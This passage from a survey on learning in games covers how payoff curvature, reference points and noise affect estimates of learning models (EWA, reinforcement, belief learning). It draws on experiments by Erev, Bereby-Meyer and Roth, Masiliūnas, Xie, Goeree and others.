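| 4 and 0 | slower | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 and −2 | faster | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 0 and −4 | faster | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 6 and 2 | slower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| −2 and −6 | slower | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.7 |

The plain square root fails because it gives the same gap for 4 and 0 as for 0 and −4. The last column, which uses values common in prospect theory, wrongly puts the group that lost 2 or 6 among the fast learners. The square root with doubled losses comes closest. Its main error is predicting that the group that earned 6 or 2 learns much more slowly than the other slow groups. A curve can therefore explain most of the pattern, but only if it is strongly bent and has a kink at zero.

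A simpler description is that subjects learned faster when only a right guess avoided a loss. Erev and colleagues built this into a model in which the learner picks among three strategies: guess one color, guess the other, or guess whichever color has led to losses less often. The third strategy helps when the payoffs are 2 and −2 or 0 and −4, but not when every outcome is a loss or none is. The model has only two free parameters, and its predictions for the nine guessing tasks were off by about 3.5 percentage points.

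Erev and colleagues also revised the reference-point model so that forgetting and the movement of the reference point both speed up when recent reinforcements are large relative to their variability. The revised model missed by about 4 points in the guessing tasks. They devised both this model and the loss-counting model after seeing the guessing data, so 12 games from earlier experiments are a fairer test. In those games the revised model did slightly better, with a typical error of 8.4 points against 9.7 for the loss-counting model.

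### What an exponent means when zero can move

These results matter for any power transformation $u(x)=x^r$ with $r$ below 1, because the curve bends most sharply near zero and flattens as payoffs grow. Suppose Ann prefers Risky exactly when she thinks Bob is more than 50% likely to play it. With payoffs of 9, 4 and 1, an economist would infer an exponent of 0.5. If the experimenter subtracts 1 from every payoff, adds 1 to Ann's show-up fee, and sees the same behavior, the inferred exponent is 0.71. If the experimenter instead adds 10 to every payoff and again sees the same behavior, it is about −0.87 (with the function's sign reversed so that it still rises). The same choices make Ann appear mildly risk averse in one version and extremely risk averse in another.

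If Ann actually took the square root of each round's payoff, her threshold for Risky would instead rise from 0.5 to 0.61 after the subtraction and fall to 0.41 after the addition. The guessing experiments do not fully support either account. Subjects with the same total earnings behaved differently, so zero cannot lie at a fixed level of total earnings. A smooth curve with zero fixed at a round payoff of 0 also fails, because it would make subjects learn more slowly with payoffs of 6 and 2 than with 4 and 0.

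### Multiplying every payoff

According to Bereby-Meyer and Erev, multiplying all payoffs by 10 had only a small effect on the speed of learning in a 1963 guessing experiment by Myers and coauthors. Every gap between payoffs would have become 10 times as large if subjects weighed payoffs in plain money, and about 3.2 times as large under a square-root curve. The result suggests that subjects judge payoffs relative to the range they encounter.

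In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) changed the size of payoffs in games where more money should push learners in different directions. The games add a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. A win pays 120 and a tie 90 in one version, while a win pays 150 and a tie 60 in the other. A defeat pays 0 in both. Dumb pays 90 against any of the three ordinary actions and 0 against itself, and an ordinary action earns 20 against Dumb. Each version has a single equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each other action one sixth of the time.

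If players respond to their opponents' past choices, play should settle near the equilibrium in the version with a 150 payoff for winning. In the other version the equilibrium is unstable, and play should spiral away from it into a cycle in which nobody chooses Dumb. The TASP of the title is the average position of this cycle. These predictions are for players who respond sharply to payoffs. If their choices are noisy enough, with $\lambda$ below about 0.17, play stays near a noisy version of the equilibrium in both games.

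Twelve subjects took part in each session, and the computer paired them anew in each of 80 rounds. Payoffs were in experimental francs, with 100 francs worth either $2 or $5. The payoff tables, matching and feedback were the same at both exchange rates. The only other difference was an extra $10 participation payment for the low-paid groups. Higher pay should leave an exact equilibrium unchanged. If choices are noisy but always near equilibrium, higher pay should make the strategy Dumb more common in both games. In a learning model, it should make Dumb more common in the stable game and less common in the unstable one.

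| Game | Dumb chosen, low pay | Dumb chosen, high pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Stable | 42.0% | 37.8% |

The drop in the unstable game supports the learning model. The smaller drop in the stable game is evidence against it, but is not statistically significant. Players kept playing Dumb in every treatment, and its share tended to rise over the 80 rounds.

The estimates of payoff sensitivity do not support the natural explanation for the effect of higher pay, which is that it made choices less noisy. Cason and colleagues measured $\lambda$ per franc, so high pay should have multiplied it by 2.5 if subjects valued dollars linearly, or by 1.6 if they valued them on a square-root curve. In the EWA model, $\lambda$ instead fell under high pay, from 0.014 to 0.011 in the unstable game and from 0.015 to 0.010 in the stable one. When they allowed subjects to differ, the average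 fell from 0.067 to 0.055 in the unstable game but rose from 0.024 to 0.067 in the stable one. All of these values are far below 0.17, so the theory does not strictly predict a cycle for these subjects.

A payoff curve could explain part of the data. If players valued payoffs by their square roots, the equilibrium share of Dumb would be 37% in the unstable game and 39% in the stable one, close to three of the four observed rates. But multiplying payoffs does not change the equilibrium for any power curve, so the curve cannot explain why higher pay lowered the rate to 26%. Noisy choice also produces shares between 25% and 50%, and slow learning is another possible explanation because play had not settled by the last round. The experiment is good evidence that the size of payoffs can affect the course of learning, but weak evidence about why.

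### Random payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

Psychologists have long known that people and animals learn more slowly when an action is rewarded only some of the time. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (2006), Bereby-Meyer and Roth tested whether such unreliable rewards also slow learning in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

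In the version with certain payoffs, players earned 10.5 cents each if both cooperated and 7.5 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 17.5 cents and the cooperator half a cent. In the random version, the same numbers were each player's percentage chance of winning $1, so the expected payoffs were identical. A third version paid the certain amounts but also showed subjects the results of lotteries that did not affect their earnings, which gave them the same information as the random version.

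In one experiment, 172 subjects played 200 rounds and changed partners after each one. Cooperation usually declines in such games as players learn to defect. With guaranteed payments, it fell to about 10% within 20 rounds, but with random payments it took about 180 rounds to fall that far. Subjects who saw irrelevant lotteries behaved like those who received guaranteed payments.

Cooperation can be worthwhile when the same two people meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other later. In a second experiment, 198 subjects played 20 matches of 10 rounds, with a new partner for each match. The table shows how often subjects cooperated at the start and end of a match.

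| Payments | Round 1, first match | Round 1, last match | Round 10, first match | Round 10, last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 61% | 93% | 22% | 7% |
| Certain, with irrelevant lotteries | 61% | 92% | 26% | 4% |
| Random | 40% | 48% | 40% | 10% |

With certain payments, subjects learned to cooperate early in a match and defect near the end. With random payments, they learned to defect at the end but hardly learned to cooperate at the start. Fewer subjects in the random-payment group also cooperated in the very first round, before anyone had experienced a lottery. Bereby-Meyer and Roth therefore compared sessions in which half the subjects cooperated at first, and still found that only subjects with certain payments learned to cooperate more.

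The difference is this large because players learn little from random payoffs. When everyone else defects, a defector wins $1 only 7.5% of the time, so 21% of people who defected for 20 rounds would never have won. With guaranteed payments, they would have earned 7.5 cents every round. Repeated play makes the problem worse, because players gain less from learning to cooperate when their partners are slow to learn it.

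Subjects did respond to their own luck. After both players had cooperated, a subject who won the lottery cooperated again 83% of the time, compared with 68% for one who lost. In the version with irrelevant lotteries, the rates were 87% and 85%. A belief learner who uses expected payoffs would not have responded differently to winning and losing. Shafran's subjects, who played coordination games with lottery payoffs, also learned partly from the amounts they drew.

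### Slow learning or risk aversion?

Bereby-Meyer and Roth argue that risk aversion cannot explain both experiments. If random payments made cooperation less attractive, cooperation should have fallen in both settings, but it rose when partners changed every round. The design supports this argument because lotteries that pay either $1 or nothing remove the effect of curved utility for money, as the lottery tickets of Dal Bó and colleagues did.

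A concave curve inside the learning rule could still slow learning. Suppose a learner stores the square root of each payoff in dollars. A lottery win still counts as 1, so the average value of an action is its chance of winning, but a certain 10.5 cents counts as 0.32 instead of 0.105. For this learner, switching from lotteries to certain payments raises the advantage of defecting against a defector from 0.07 to 0.20, and the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection from 0.03 to 0.05.

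A logit learner with this curve would therefore learn faster from certain payments in both experiments, as the subjects did, even if randomness had no effect of its own. The two explanations make the same predictions here, and both may be right. The results are clearer evidence against a strongly convex curve. With squared payoffs, the advantage of defecting against a defector would be about 12 times smaller with certain payments than with lotteries, so subjects should have learned much more slowly from certain payments unless the randomness of lotteries slowed learning enough to outweigh the effect of the curve.

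### Contests with the noise removed

*Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information* (Masiliūnas, 2023) varied payoff risk and feedback together. Two players each start with 8 points and decide how many to spend competing for a prize of 8 points. A player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, and they keep whatever they don't spend. In equilibrium, both spend 2 points. Spending more than 2 is a mistake whatever the other player does, but people in experiments usually overspend.

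Masiliūnas compared this contest with three variants that had the same expected payoff for every pair of choices. In one, the players split the prize in proportion to their spending, so there was no lottery. In another, they split the prize, but each unspent point became a chance of winning 8 points. In the last, both the prize and the unspent points were at stake in lotteries. Each variant had 36 subjects, who played 40 rounds with changing partners. In rounds 11 to 30 they could see what any other level of spending would have earned them in that round. The table gives the results for the last ten rounds, when subjects no longer saw this information.

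| What was random | Average spending | Pairs in equilibrium | Choices that were clear mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.99 | 88% | 3% |
| Prize | 3.28 | 3% | 72% |
| Unspent points | 2.60 | 17% | 42% |
| Both | 2.95 | 8% | 57% |

A calculation shows why forgone payoffs alone were not enough. If the opponent spends 2, spending 4 instead of 2 lowers a player's earnings by 0.67 points on average. A random prize makes payoffs vary so much that the player would need to try each option about 270 times before the difference in average earnings was twice its standard error. Forgone payoffs show both options under the same draw, which cuts this to about 80 rounds, but subjects had only 20. Without a lottery, the same comparison shows the 0.67-point difference exactly after one round.

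Masiliūnas then ran the experiment online with 142 students, a finer range of choices, and control groups that never saw forgone payoffs. Without the lottery, 37% of pairs ended in equilibrium if subjects had seen forgone payoffs and 3% if they had not. With the lottery, the figures were 0% and 4%. Removing the lottery was therefore not enough by itself either.

A curved valuation of money explains these results poorly. Without a lottery, a curve doesn't change the best response to any given choice by the opponent, yet subjects still overspent in the first ten rounds. A taste for risk would make people spend more on a random prize, but Masiliūnas found that the predicted effect was much smaller than the observed one and should have appeared from the start. A taste for winning doesn't explain the results either, because it predicts spending below 2 when the unspent points are random, and those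 subjects spent 2.60. Slow learning from noisy payoffs fits the results best. Seeing forgone payoffs may also have spared subjects a calculation, because without a lottery these payoffs directly show the best response to the opponent's last choice.

The comparison of fitted models supports the same conclusion. Masiliūnas combined reinforcement learning, belief learning and several nonstandard preferences, including risk attitudes, in one version of EWA. Adding reinforcement learning to a model with belief learning and all the preferences improved the log-likelihood by 1,301 points, while adding belief learning and the preferences to a reinforcement learning model improved it by only 259. When the combined model already included reinforcement learning, adding the preferences worsened its predictions for 48 subjects left out of the estimation.

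The estimated payoff curve also depended on which kind of learning the model allowed. In belief learning with all the preferences, the exponent was 2.18, which implies that the subjects were strongly risk loving. Adding reinforcement learning to the model and fitting it to the same choices gave an exponent of 0.35, which implies that they were strongly risk averse. In the belief-learning model, only a taste for risk can account for people continuing to take a bad gamble, so their slow learning appears as risk loving.

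## Estimating the payoff transformation from subjects' choices

Masiliūnas's subjects looked strongly risk loving or strongly risk averse depending on which kinds of learning the fitted model allowed. Economists observe what subjects chose and earned but not how they weighed their payoffs, so they have to estimate the payoff curve and the learning rule together, and a mistake about one distorts the estimate of the other.

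### What a record of choices can show

Xie treats the payoff curve as an unknown increasing function and estimates it jointly with a learning rule that has EWA and payoff assessment as special cases. This is the rule behind Xie's simulated paths. In the notation used earlier for EWA, with the same $N(t)$, it is

$$A_k(t)=\frac{\phi_k\,N(t-1)A_k(t-1)+w_k\,u(\pi_k(t))}{N(t)}.$$

The retention rate $\phi_k$ is $\phi_1$ if the player has just played action $k$ and $\phi_0$ otherwise. As before, the weight $w_k$ is 1 for the action played. For an unplayed action, it is $\delta_1$ if that action would have paid at least as much as the one played and $\delta_0$ if it would have paid less. EWA is the case with $\phi_0=\phi_1$ and $\delta_0=\delta_1$.

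Since the scale of $u$ and the sensitivity $\lambda$ cannot be told apart, Xie sets $\lambda$ to 1. Curvature survives this step because it is a ratio of utility differences. In the running example, the ratio

$$\frac{u(9)-u(4)}{u(4)-u(1)}$$

is 1.67 for plain money, 1 for the square root and 4.33 for squares, whatever the unit of utility.

An economist can estimate only differences of this kind from a belief learner's choices, because adding a constant to $u$ doesn't change those choices. Other learners also respond to the level of $u$, so in principle an economist can estimate the level too. Xie shows that with enough subjects, three rounds of a single game suffice if $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ differ. The two attractions then fade at different rates, so later choices depend on each attraction and not only on the gap between them.

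If the two retention rates are equal, the payoff table has to meet further conditions, and symmetric games with two actions, such as the running example, do not meet them. Counting equations shows why. Each of the four possible outcomes changes Ann's attraction to Risky, relative to Safe, by one amount that an economist can infer from later choices:

| Outcome | Change in Risky relative to Safe |
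|---|---|
| Both play Risky | $u(9)-\delta_0u(4)$ |
| Ann plays Risky, Bob plays Safe | $u(1)-\delta_1u(4)$ |
| Ann plays Safe, Bob plays Risky | $\delta_1u(9)-u(4)$ |
| Both play Safe | $\delta_0u(1)-u(4)$ |

That leaves four numbers to determine five unknowns. The three learners below all have changes of $2$, $-0.6$, $0.4$ and $-1.5$, so they have the same choice probabilities after every history if they start with the same gap between attractions. The last column gives the power curve with the same best-response threshold.

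| $\delta_0$ | $\delta_1$ | $u(1)$ | $u(4)$ | $u(9)$ | Equivalent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.08 | 2.36 | 3.89 | 0.67 |

An economist could not determine which row is right even with data from a million pairs playing this game. A second game in which Safe pays 6 would help, because it adds only one unknown, $u(6)$, but four more changes to measure. Assuming $\delta_0=\delta_1$, as EWA does, also removes the ambiguity, but only by ruling out all three of these learners.

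Even when a model passes such tests, the data may vary too little to estimate its parameters. In *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000) give conditions under which the parameters of EWA are identified when utility equals money. They note that if subjects find the best action early, their choices stop changing and provide little further information for estimation. In their simulations, they could not estimate $\rho$ or the starting experience $N(0)$ with reasonable precision.

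Coordination games pose a particular problem for estimation because pairs lock in to one outcome. Once Ann and Bob both settle on Risky, further rounds give almost no information about how they weigh the 1 that a lone Risky player earns. Cabrales and García-Fontes point out that estimates from such a history can stay biased however long it runs. An experimenter estimating the payoff curve from a coordination game therefore needs many pairs more than many rounds.

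### Recovering a known curve from simulated subjects

An estimation method can be tested on simulated subjects whose learning rule is known. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four econometric approaches this way, and all of them had difficulty identifying the rule that had generated the data. According to Xie, the simulated samples had 40 subjects, a common size at the time.

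James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the cause by simulating EWA bidders in 50 auctions. Bidders with very different parameters often ended with bidding probabilities that a statistical test could not tell apart. In some settings, bidders with identical parameters ended with clearly different probabilities when the random draws in the auctions changed.

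Xie repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 1,000 simulated subjects who played the running example in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. All had the utility $\sqrt{x}$ and the benchmark learning parameters from Xie's simulated paths. The table shows average estimates over 100 such experiments under different assumptions about utility.

| Parameter | True value | Utility set to $x$ | Utility set to $\sqrt{x}+2$ | Utility estimated |
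|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| $\phi_0$ | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| $\phi_1$ | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| $\delta_0$ | 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| $\delta_1$ | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Treating money as utility has little effect on the estimated retention rates but badly distorts the weights on forgone payoffs. It makes subjects appear to give more weight to forgone payoffs that are worse than what they got, when in fact they give more weight to better ones.

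The changes in attraction explain this. For these subjects, matching on Risky moves the gap by 2 and matching on Safe moves it by $-1.5$, a ratio of 1.33. With money as utility, the ratio is $(9-4\delta_0)/(4-\delta_0)$, which equals 2 at the true $\delta_0$ of 0.5 and 1.67 at $\delta_0=1$. It falls to 1.33 only when $\delta_0$ is about 1.4. Because the model has no curve to reduce the 9, the estimated $\delta_0$ rises to offset it with more weight on the forgone 4. The same calculation for the two mismatched outcomes gives a $\delta_1$ of 0.53, close to Xie's 0.52.

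The column for $\sqrt{x}+2$ has the right curvature and is wrong only in the constant, but its weights are still far off. Controlling for subjects' risk attitudes, for example with a separate lottery task, would therefore not be enough to estimate these weights correctly.

When Xie estimated the utilities of 1, 4 and 9 as free numbers, the estimates averaged 0.99, 2.01 and 3.03, very close to the true values. But the standard deviation of the last estimate was 0.43, so a single experiment with 1,000 subjects could put it at 2.3 or 3.8. Errors in the three utilities may go in the same direction, in which case the curvature would be better determined than the levels. In a similar test with EWA learners, where the model has fewer parameters, the standard deviation was only 0.19.

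These conditions are favorable because every simulated subject is identical and follows exactly the rule that Xie fits, which is not true of students in a laboratory.

### Xie's estimates from twelve games

Xie then turned to data from an experiment by Selten and Chmura, which Chmura, Goerg and Selten had used to compare learning models. The 864 subjects each played one of 12 games for 200 rounds, always in the same role but against randomly changing opponents. They knew the full payoff table and saw the opponent's choice after each round. A hundred points were worth 1.60 euros, and the average subject earned about 24 euros.

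This is the first of the twelve games:

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays X | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Row plays Y | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

All twelve games are generalized matching pennies games. If Row plays X, Column does best with Y. Row then does best by switching to Y, Column by switching to X, and Row by switching back to X. Each game has a single equilibrium, in which both players randomize, so none is a coordination game.

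Some subjects chose the same action in all 200 rounds or otherwise ignored the opponent. Xie ran a separate regression for each subject and kept only the 463 whose choices depended significantly on what the opponent had done in the previous round. Giving each of the 19 different payoffs its own utility would have made the estimation very slow, so Xie approximated the curve with a cubic:

$$u(m)=-0.0738+0.1108\,m-0.0075\,m^2+0.0002\,m^3.$$

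The table compares the fit of several models. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Utility | $\phi_0$ | $\phi_1$ | $\delta_0$ | $\delta_1$ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Estimated | 0.25 | 0.92 | 2.60 | 3.17 | −46,141 |
| Full | Money | 0.29 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 2.20 | −47,012 |
| One retention rate | Estimated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.77 | −47,117 |
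| EWA | Estimated | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −47,141 |

The estimated curve improves the log-likelihood by 871 points, and a statistical test firmly rejects the hypothesis that utility equals money. The improvement per choice is small, though. Across some 92,600 choices, the curve raises the typical probability that the model gives to the subject's actual choice from 60.2% to 60.8%, where a coin flip would give 50%. The learning rule matters at least as much as the curve, since the full model with plain money payoffs fits better than EWA with an estimated curve.

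Xie uses the retention rates to interpret the full model's weights on forgone payoffs, 2.60 and 3.17. A subject carries over 92% of the attraction of the action just played but only 25% of the attraction of the other action, so the subject judges the current action on its long record and the alternative mostly on what it would have paid in the last round. This is a better interpretation than that subjects cared more about what they missed than about what they earned.

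Over many rounds, forgone payoffs count for about a third as much as received ones. The estimate of $\rho$ is zero, so attractions are discounted sums. If an action pays $u$ every round and the subject keeps playing it, its attraction settles at $u/(1-0.92)$, or about 12 times $u$. If the subject never plays it but sees the same payoff, its attraction settles at only 3.4 to 4.2 times $u$.

Xie also reports a payoff-assessment model with a far worse log-likelihood of −52,405. That model sets $\phi_0$ to zero, which erases an action's attraction as soon as the subject plays the other action. Sarin and Vahid's learner leaves the unplayed action's attraction unchanged, so the result is weak evidence about their rule.

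The fitted utility of zero points is $-0.07$, significantly below zero, and Xie concludes that subjects regard a round that pays nothing as a failure. By the printed coefficients, utility turns positive at about 0.7 points, so even a single point counts as a mild success. That threshold is far below subjects' average payoff per round, so the estimate gives little support to the idea that subjects compare each payoff with their usual earnings.

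To check that the full model was not just fitting noise, Xie estimated it on six of the games and predicted play in the other six, then did the reverse. In both directions, the full model predicted much better than every restricted version, by about as much as in the data used for fitting. The restricted versions, with or without a free curve, predicted about equally well.

The two sets of games are very similar. The partner of the game above adds 4 points to both of Row's payoffs when Column plays Y, and 4 points to both of Column's when Row plays X. The other five pairs differ in the same way, by 2 or 3 points. A belief learner who values plain money would play both versions alike, since neither player's choice affects their own bonus. With a concave curve, the bonus changes the utility difference between actions. When Column plays Y, Row's second action beats the first by 10 points in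 both versions, but the difference in fitted utility is 0.56 in the original and only about 0.3 in the partner. So the check is a relevant test of whether payoff levels matter, but a weak test of whether the curve would carry over to a different kind of game.

### Are these subjects risk averse?

Xie describes the estimated curve as concave and the subjects as risk averse. This is right for small payoffs. An even chance of 8 points or nothing is worth about 2.8 points under the estimated curve, the same as under a power function with an exponent of 0.66.

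The estimated curve is convex over large payoffs. The second derivative of the printed cubic is $-0.0150+0.0012\,m$, which is negative below 12.5 points and positive above. The payoffs in the experiment run up to 22, and six of the nineteen exceed 12.5. The exact inflection point is uncertain because a coefficient printed as 0.0002 could be anything from 0.00015 to 0.00025. Rounding alone would allow an inflection point between 9.9 and 16.8 points. But Xie also reports that the curve rises throughout, which a cubic with these coefficients can do only if its inflection point is below about 14.9. The payoffs of 16, 17, 18 and 22 points are therefore on the convex part.

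The data show diminishing weight on payoffs up to about 10 points but don't settle the shape beyond that. The cubic's bend at higher payoffs is not good evidence that subjects love risk when the stakes are larger, because a cubic with this much initial curvature has to bend back somewhere and high payoffs were rare in some of the games. In the equilibrium of the game shown above, Column earns the 18 in fewer than one round in a hundred.

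The selection of subjects also complicates the interpretation. Xie dropped 401 people, or 46% of the sample, for not reacting to the opponent's last choice. In the game above, a very cautious Row could play Y in every round and earn 9 or 10 each time, and the regression would classify them as a non-learner. A gambler who always played X would be excluded too. The filter also selects for people with short memories, since someone who learns slowly from a hundred rounds barely responds to the latest one. Part of the heavy weight on recent forgone payoffs may therefore come from this choice of sample.

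Another possibility is that subjects care about each other's earnings. In Xie's model, utility depends only on the subject's own money, but the largest payoffs in these games usually come with a small payoff for the opponent, as in the cell that pays 0 and 18. A subject who dislikes being far ahead would value the 18 less than the model assumes and appear to have a concave curve.

None of the twelve games has an outcome to coordinate on, so these estimates can't show how the curve affects coordination. *Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory* (Xie, 2021) later reanalyzed a large coordination experiment by Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, and illustrated how much it matters to estimate the constant in the utility function instead of setting the utility of zero dollars to zero.

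### Estimates that leave learning out

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, estimated a payoff curve from the same family of games without a learning model. They used quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses by the logit formula and correctly anticipates how noisily the other chooses. They fitted two parameters, the amount of noise and the exponent of a power function, to the overall frequency of each choice.

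Goeree and colleagues designed a game to separate noise from dislike of risk. Each player chooses between a safe action that pays 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. In equilibrium, risk-neutral players choose the risky action 53% of the time as Column and 47% as Row. Goeree and colleagues prove that no amount of noise can push Column's rate below 50% if players are risk neutral, whereas a more concave payoff curve lowers it. In the experiment, Column players took the risky action only 35% of the time, and less than half the time in all six sessions.

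They also fitted the model to two earlier sets of experiments, one by Ochs and one by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. In terms of the exponent $r$ in $x^r$, the estimates were:

| Data | Exponent | Noise parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs | 0.58 | 0.010 |
| Safe and risky actions | 0.56 | 0.150 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 0.57 | 0.042 |

The exponents are nearly the same, but the noise varies by a factor of 15, which Goeree and colleagues attribute to differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures. An economist who assumed the same noise everywhere would have had to explain this variation with the curvature of the payoff transformation.

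Ochs's games show the effect of the exponent. Row could win a prize of 1, 4 or 9 in one cell, and all the other prizes were 0 or 1. In equilibrium, the size of that prize should not affect Row's choices, but Row players chose the action that could win it more often when it was larger. Noisy choice explains the direction of this effect but overpredicts its size. With an exponent of 0.58, a prize of 9 counts for only 3.6 times as much as a prize of 1, which brings the prediction close to the data.

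Ochs paid subjects in lottery tickets to remove the effect of risk attitudes, but Goeree and colleagues conclude that the method failed. Subjects may have weighted the points themselves nonlinearly, as in the stag hunts of Dal Bó and colleagues.

The model without learning doesn't rule out another explanation. Over ten rounds of a game with payoffs of 370 and 10, a learner with no payoff curve can also come to avoid a risky action, either because a reinforcement rule dilutes large payoffs or because a few bad draws put the learner off. The best evidence against this explanation is that the same subjects also made ten choices between lotteries with known odds and the same four payoffs, and those choices gave an exponent of 0.69. The lotteries left nothing to learn, so some of the caution exists before any learning. The exponent in the game is slightly lower, so learning may add to that caution.

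The curvature could instead be in how players weigh probabilities. Goeree and colleagues fitted a version in which players value money linearly but misweigh probabilities. Its log-likelihood on Ochs's data was −2,075, against −2,072 for the payoff curve. However, the fitted version gave small probabilities too little weight, while most research on lotteries finds that people give them too much.

### Fitting one rule to people who differ

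Xie's estimates assume that all 463 subjects share the same learning parameters. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, shows that such pooling can seriously bias comparisons between learning models. If subjects' parameters differ, pooled estimation tends to favor reinforcement learning over belief learning, both in comparisons of how well the two models fit and in estimates of each one's weight in a mixed model.

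Differences in risk attitude alone can cause this kind of bias. Suppose that everyone in a large group is a belief learner and has seen others play Risky 45% of the time in the running example. Those who value money linearly have a threshold of 0.375 and play Risky, while those with a square-root curve have a threshold of 0.5 and play Safe. Each person repeats their choice in the next round. A belief model with one curve for everybody can't explain why people with the same information keep choosing differently. A reinforcement model fits well, because whoever chose Risky last time chooses it again. The fitted model would therefore include a good deal of reinforcement, even though nobody in the group learns that way.

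Lasting differences between people could also explain the gap between Xie's retention rates, 0.92 for the chosen action and 0.25 for the other. The gap makes the fitted learner tend to repeat past choices, and such differences would produce the same pattern. Xie acknowledges that subjects differ, but estimated a single learner because estimating a mixture of types together with an unknown curve would have been too hard to compute.

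Estimating a separate learning model for each person is usually not feasible either. Cabrales and García-Fontes found serious biases in samples of 30 to 50 rounds, the usual length of an experiment. They recommend assuming that each person's parameters come from a common distribution and estimating that distribution, a method with little or no bias even in short samples. Wilcox finds that models with random parameters greatly reduce the bias from pooling, even when the assumed distribution is wrong.

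Bland, in *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction*, applies this approach to the games of Cason and colleagues, which add the action Dumb to rock-paper-scissors. The pooled estimate of the weight on forgone payoffs was 0.007. Giving each subject their own parameters raised the average to 0.07. Wilcox's result predicts an increase, but this one is tiny, and almost every individual estimate was still close to zero, so pooling does not seem to explain why these subjects look like reinforcement learners.

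Bland's estimated weight of 0.07 is far below the 0.78 that Xie estimated for EWA in matching-pennies games. Bland treated money as utility and kept every subject, while Xie estimated a payoff curve and kept only subjects who reacted to their opponents. The games also differed. In Xie's recovery test with EWA learners, treating money as utility lowered the estimated weight from 0.50 to 0.39, so the curve could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

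Pooling also affects models without learning. According to *Homogeneity Bias*, fitting a single logit sensitivity to people whose sensitivities differ need not give consistent results from one game to the next. This may partly explain why the noise parameters of Goeree and colleagues vary so much. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) cite the findings of Salmon and Wilcox as one reason their survey omits much of the work that fits learning models to experiments.

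### Evidence of risk-loving subjects

Some subjects may have a convex curve even if the pooled exponent is below 1. Goeree and colleagues collected lottery choices that give a separate measure for each person. Of 78 subjects, 54 made risk-averse choices, 13 were close to risk neutral and 11 were risk loving, with exponents above 1.2. Only one had an exponent above 1.56. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) used a similar list of lotteries and also found that most subjects are risk averse and few are risk loving when the stakes are a few dollars.

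Goeree and colleagues also estimated how much exponents vary between players in their game with a safe and a risky action. The mean was 0.45 and the variance 0.40. If the distribution is normal, about one player in five has an exponent above 1, which is close to the share in the lottery task. By comparison, in the running example more than 26% of an otherwise logarithmic population would have to square their payoffs (an exponent of 2) to move the group from Safe to Risky in the long run.

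Neither Xie nor Bland fits a separate payoff curve to each learner, so their results can't show whether the risk-loving minority learns differently. Estimates from play can also make subjects look risk-loving when they aren't, as the exponent of 2.18 from Masiliūnas's belief-learning model suggests.

In another example, Isaac and James found subjects who seemed risk averse in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The same subjects seemed risk seeking in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, where a person names a price for an item and a random draw then determines the price of the trade. People name prices that are too high in both settings. This looks like caution in an auction, since a higher bid gives up profit for a better chance of winning, but like a taste for risk in the other procedure. In earlier simulations, James and Reagle reproduced both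 patterns with a single set of EWA parameters that combined almost no weight on forgone payoffs with a long memory.

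## Tests of how well learning models predict play in games

Economists test learning models in three main ways. The easiest test is fit, in which the modeler chooses the parameters that bring the model closest to a set of data and reports how close it came. In next-choice prediction, the model uses everything a subject has done and seen so far to assign a probability to each action in the next round. In new-game prediction, the modeler estimates the parameters from some games and then simulates play in a game not used in the estimation.

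A model can do well on one test and badly on another. Once Ann and Bob have settled on Safe, the rule "repeat the last choice" predicts nearly all their later choices, but it can't predict whether a new pair will settle on Safe or Risky.

To find out whether a payoff transformation helps, a researcher has to run the same model with and without it. Xie did this, and the estimated curve improved predictions for closely related games left out of the estimation. Most well-known comparisons of learning models included no such check, and many of the games they used could not have revealed a difference.

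### Twelve experiments and one parameter

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find in which people played a game with a single, randomized equilibrium for 100 periods or more, and added a new one. They fitted their models to all the games together, then predicted each experiment by simulating it with parameters estimated from the others. Their simplest model was the reinforcement rule with one free parameter, the size of the starting attractions. An extended version let old payoffs fade and some reinforcement spill over to other actions.

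Sarin and Vahid tested the payoff assessment model on the same 12 games and compared its scores with those of Erev and Roth. The table converts the scores into typical errors, in percentage points, in predicting how often players chose an action in a block of rounds. It has separate figures for the five games that Suppes and Atkinson designed in 1960.

| Model | All 12 games, fitted | Five Suppes–Atkinson games | Seven other games | Each game predicted from the other 11 |
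|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 18.9 | 26.5 | 10.6 | no parameters |
| Reinforcement, 1 parameter | 10.0 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| Payoff assessment, 1 parameter | 9.6 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
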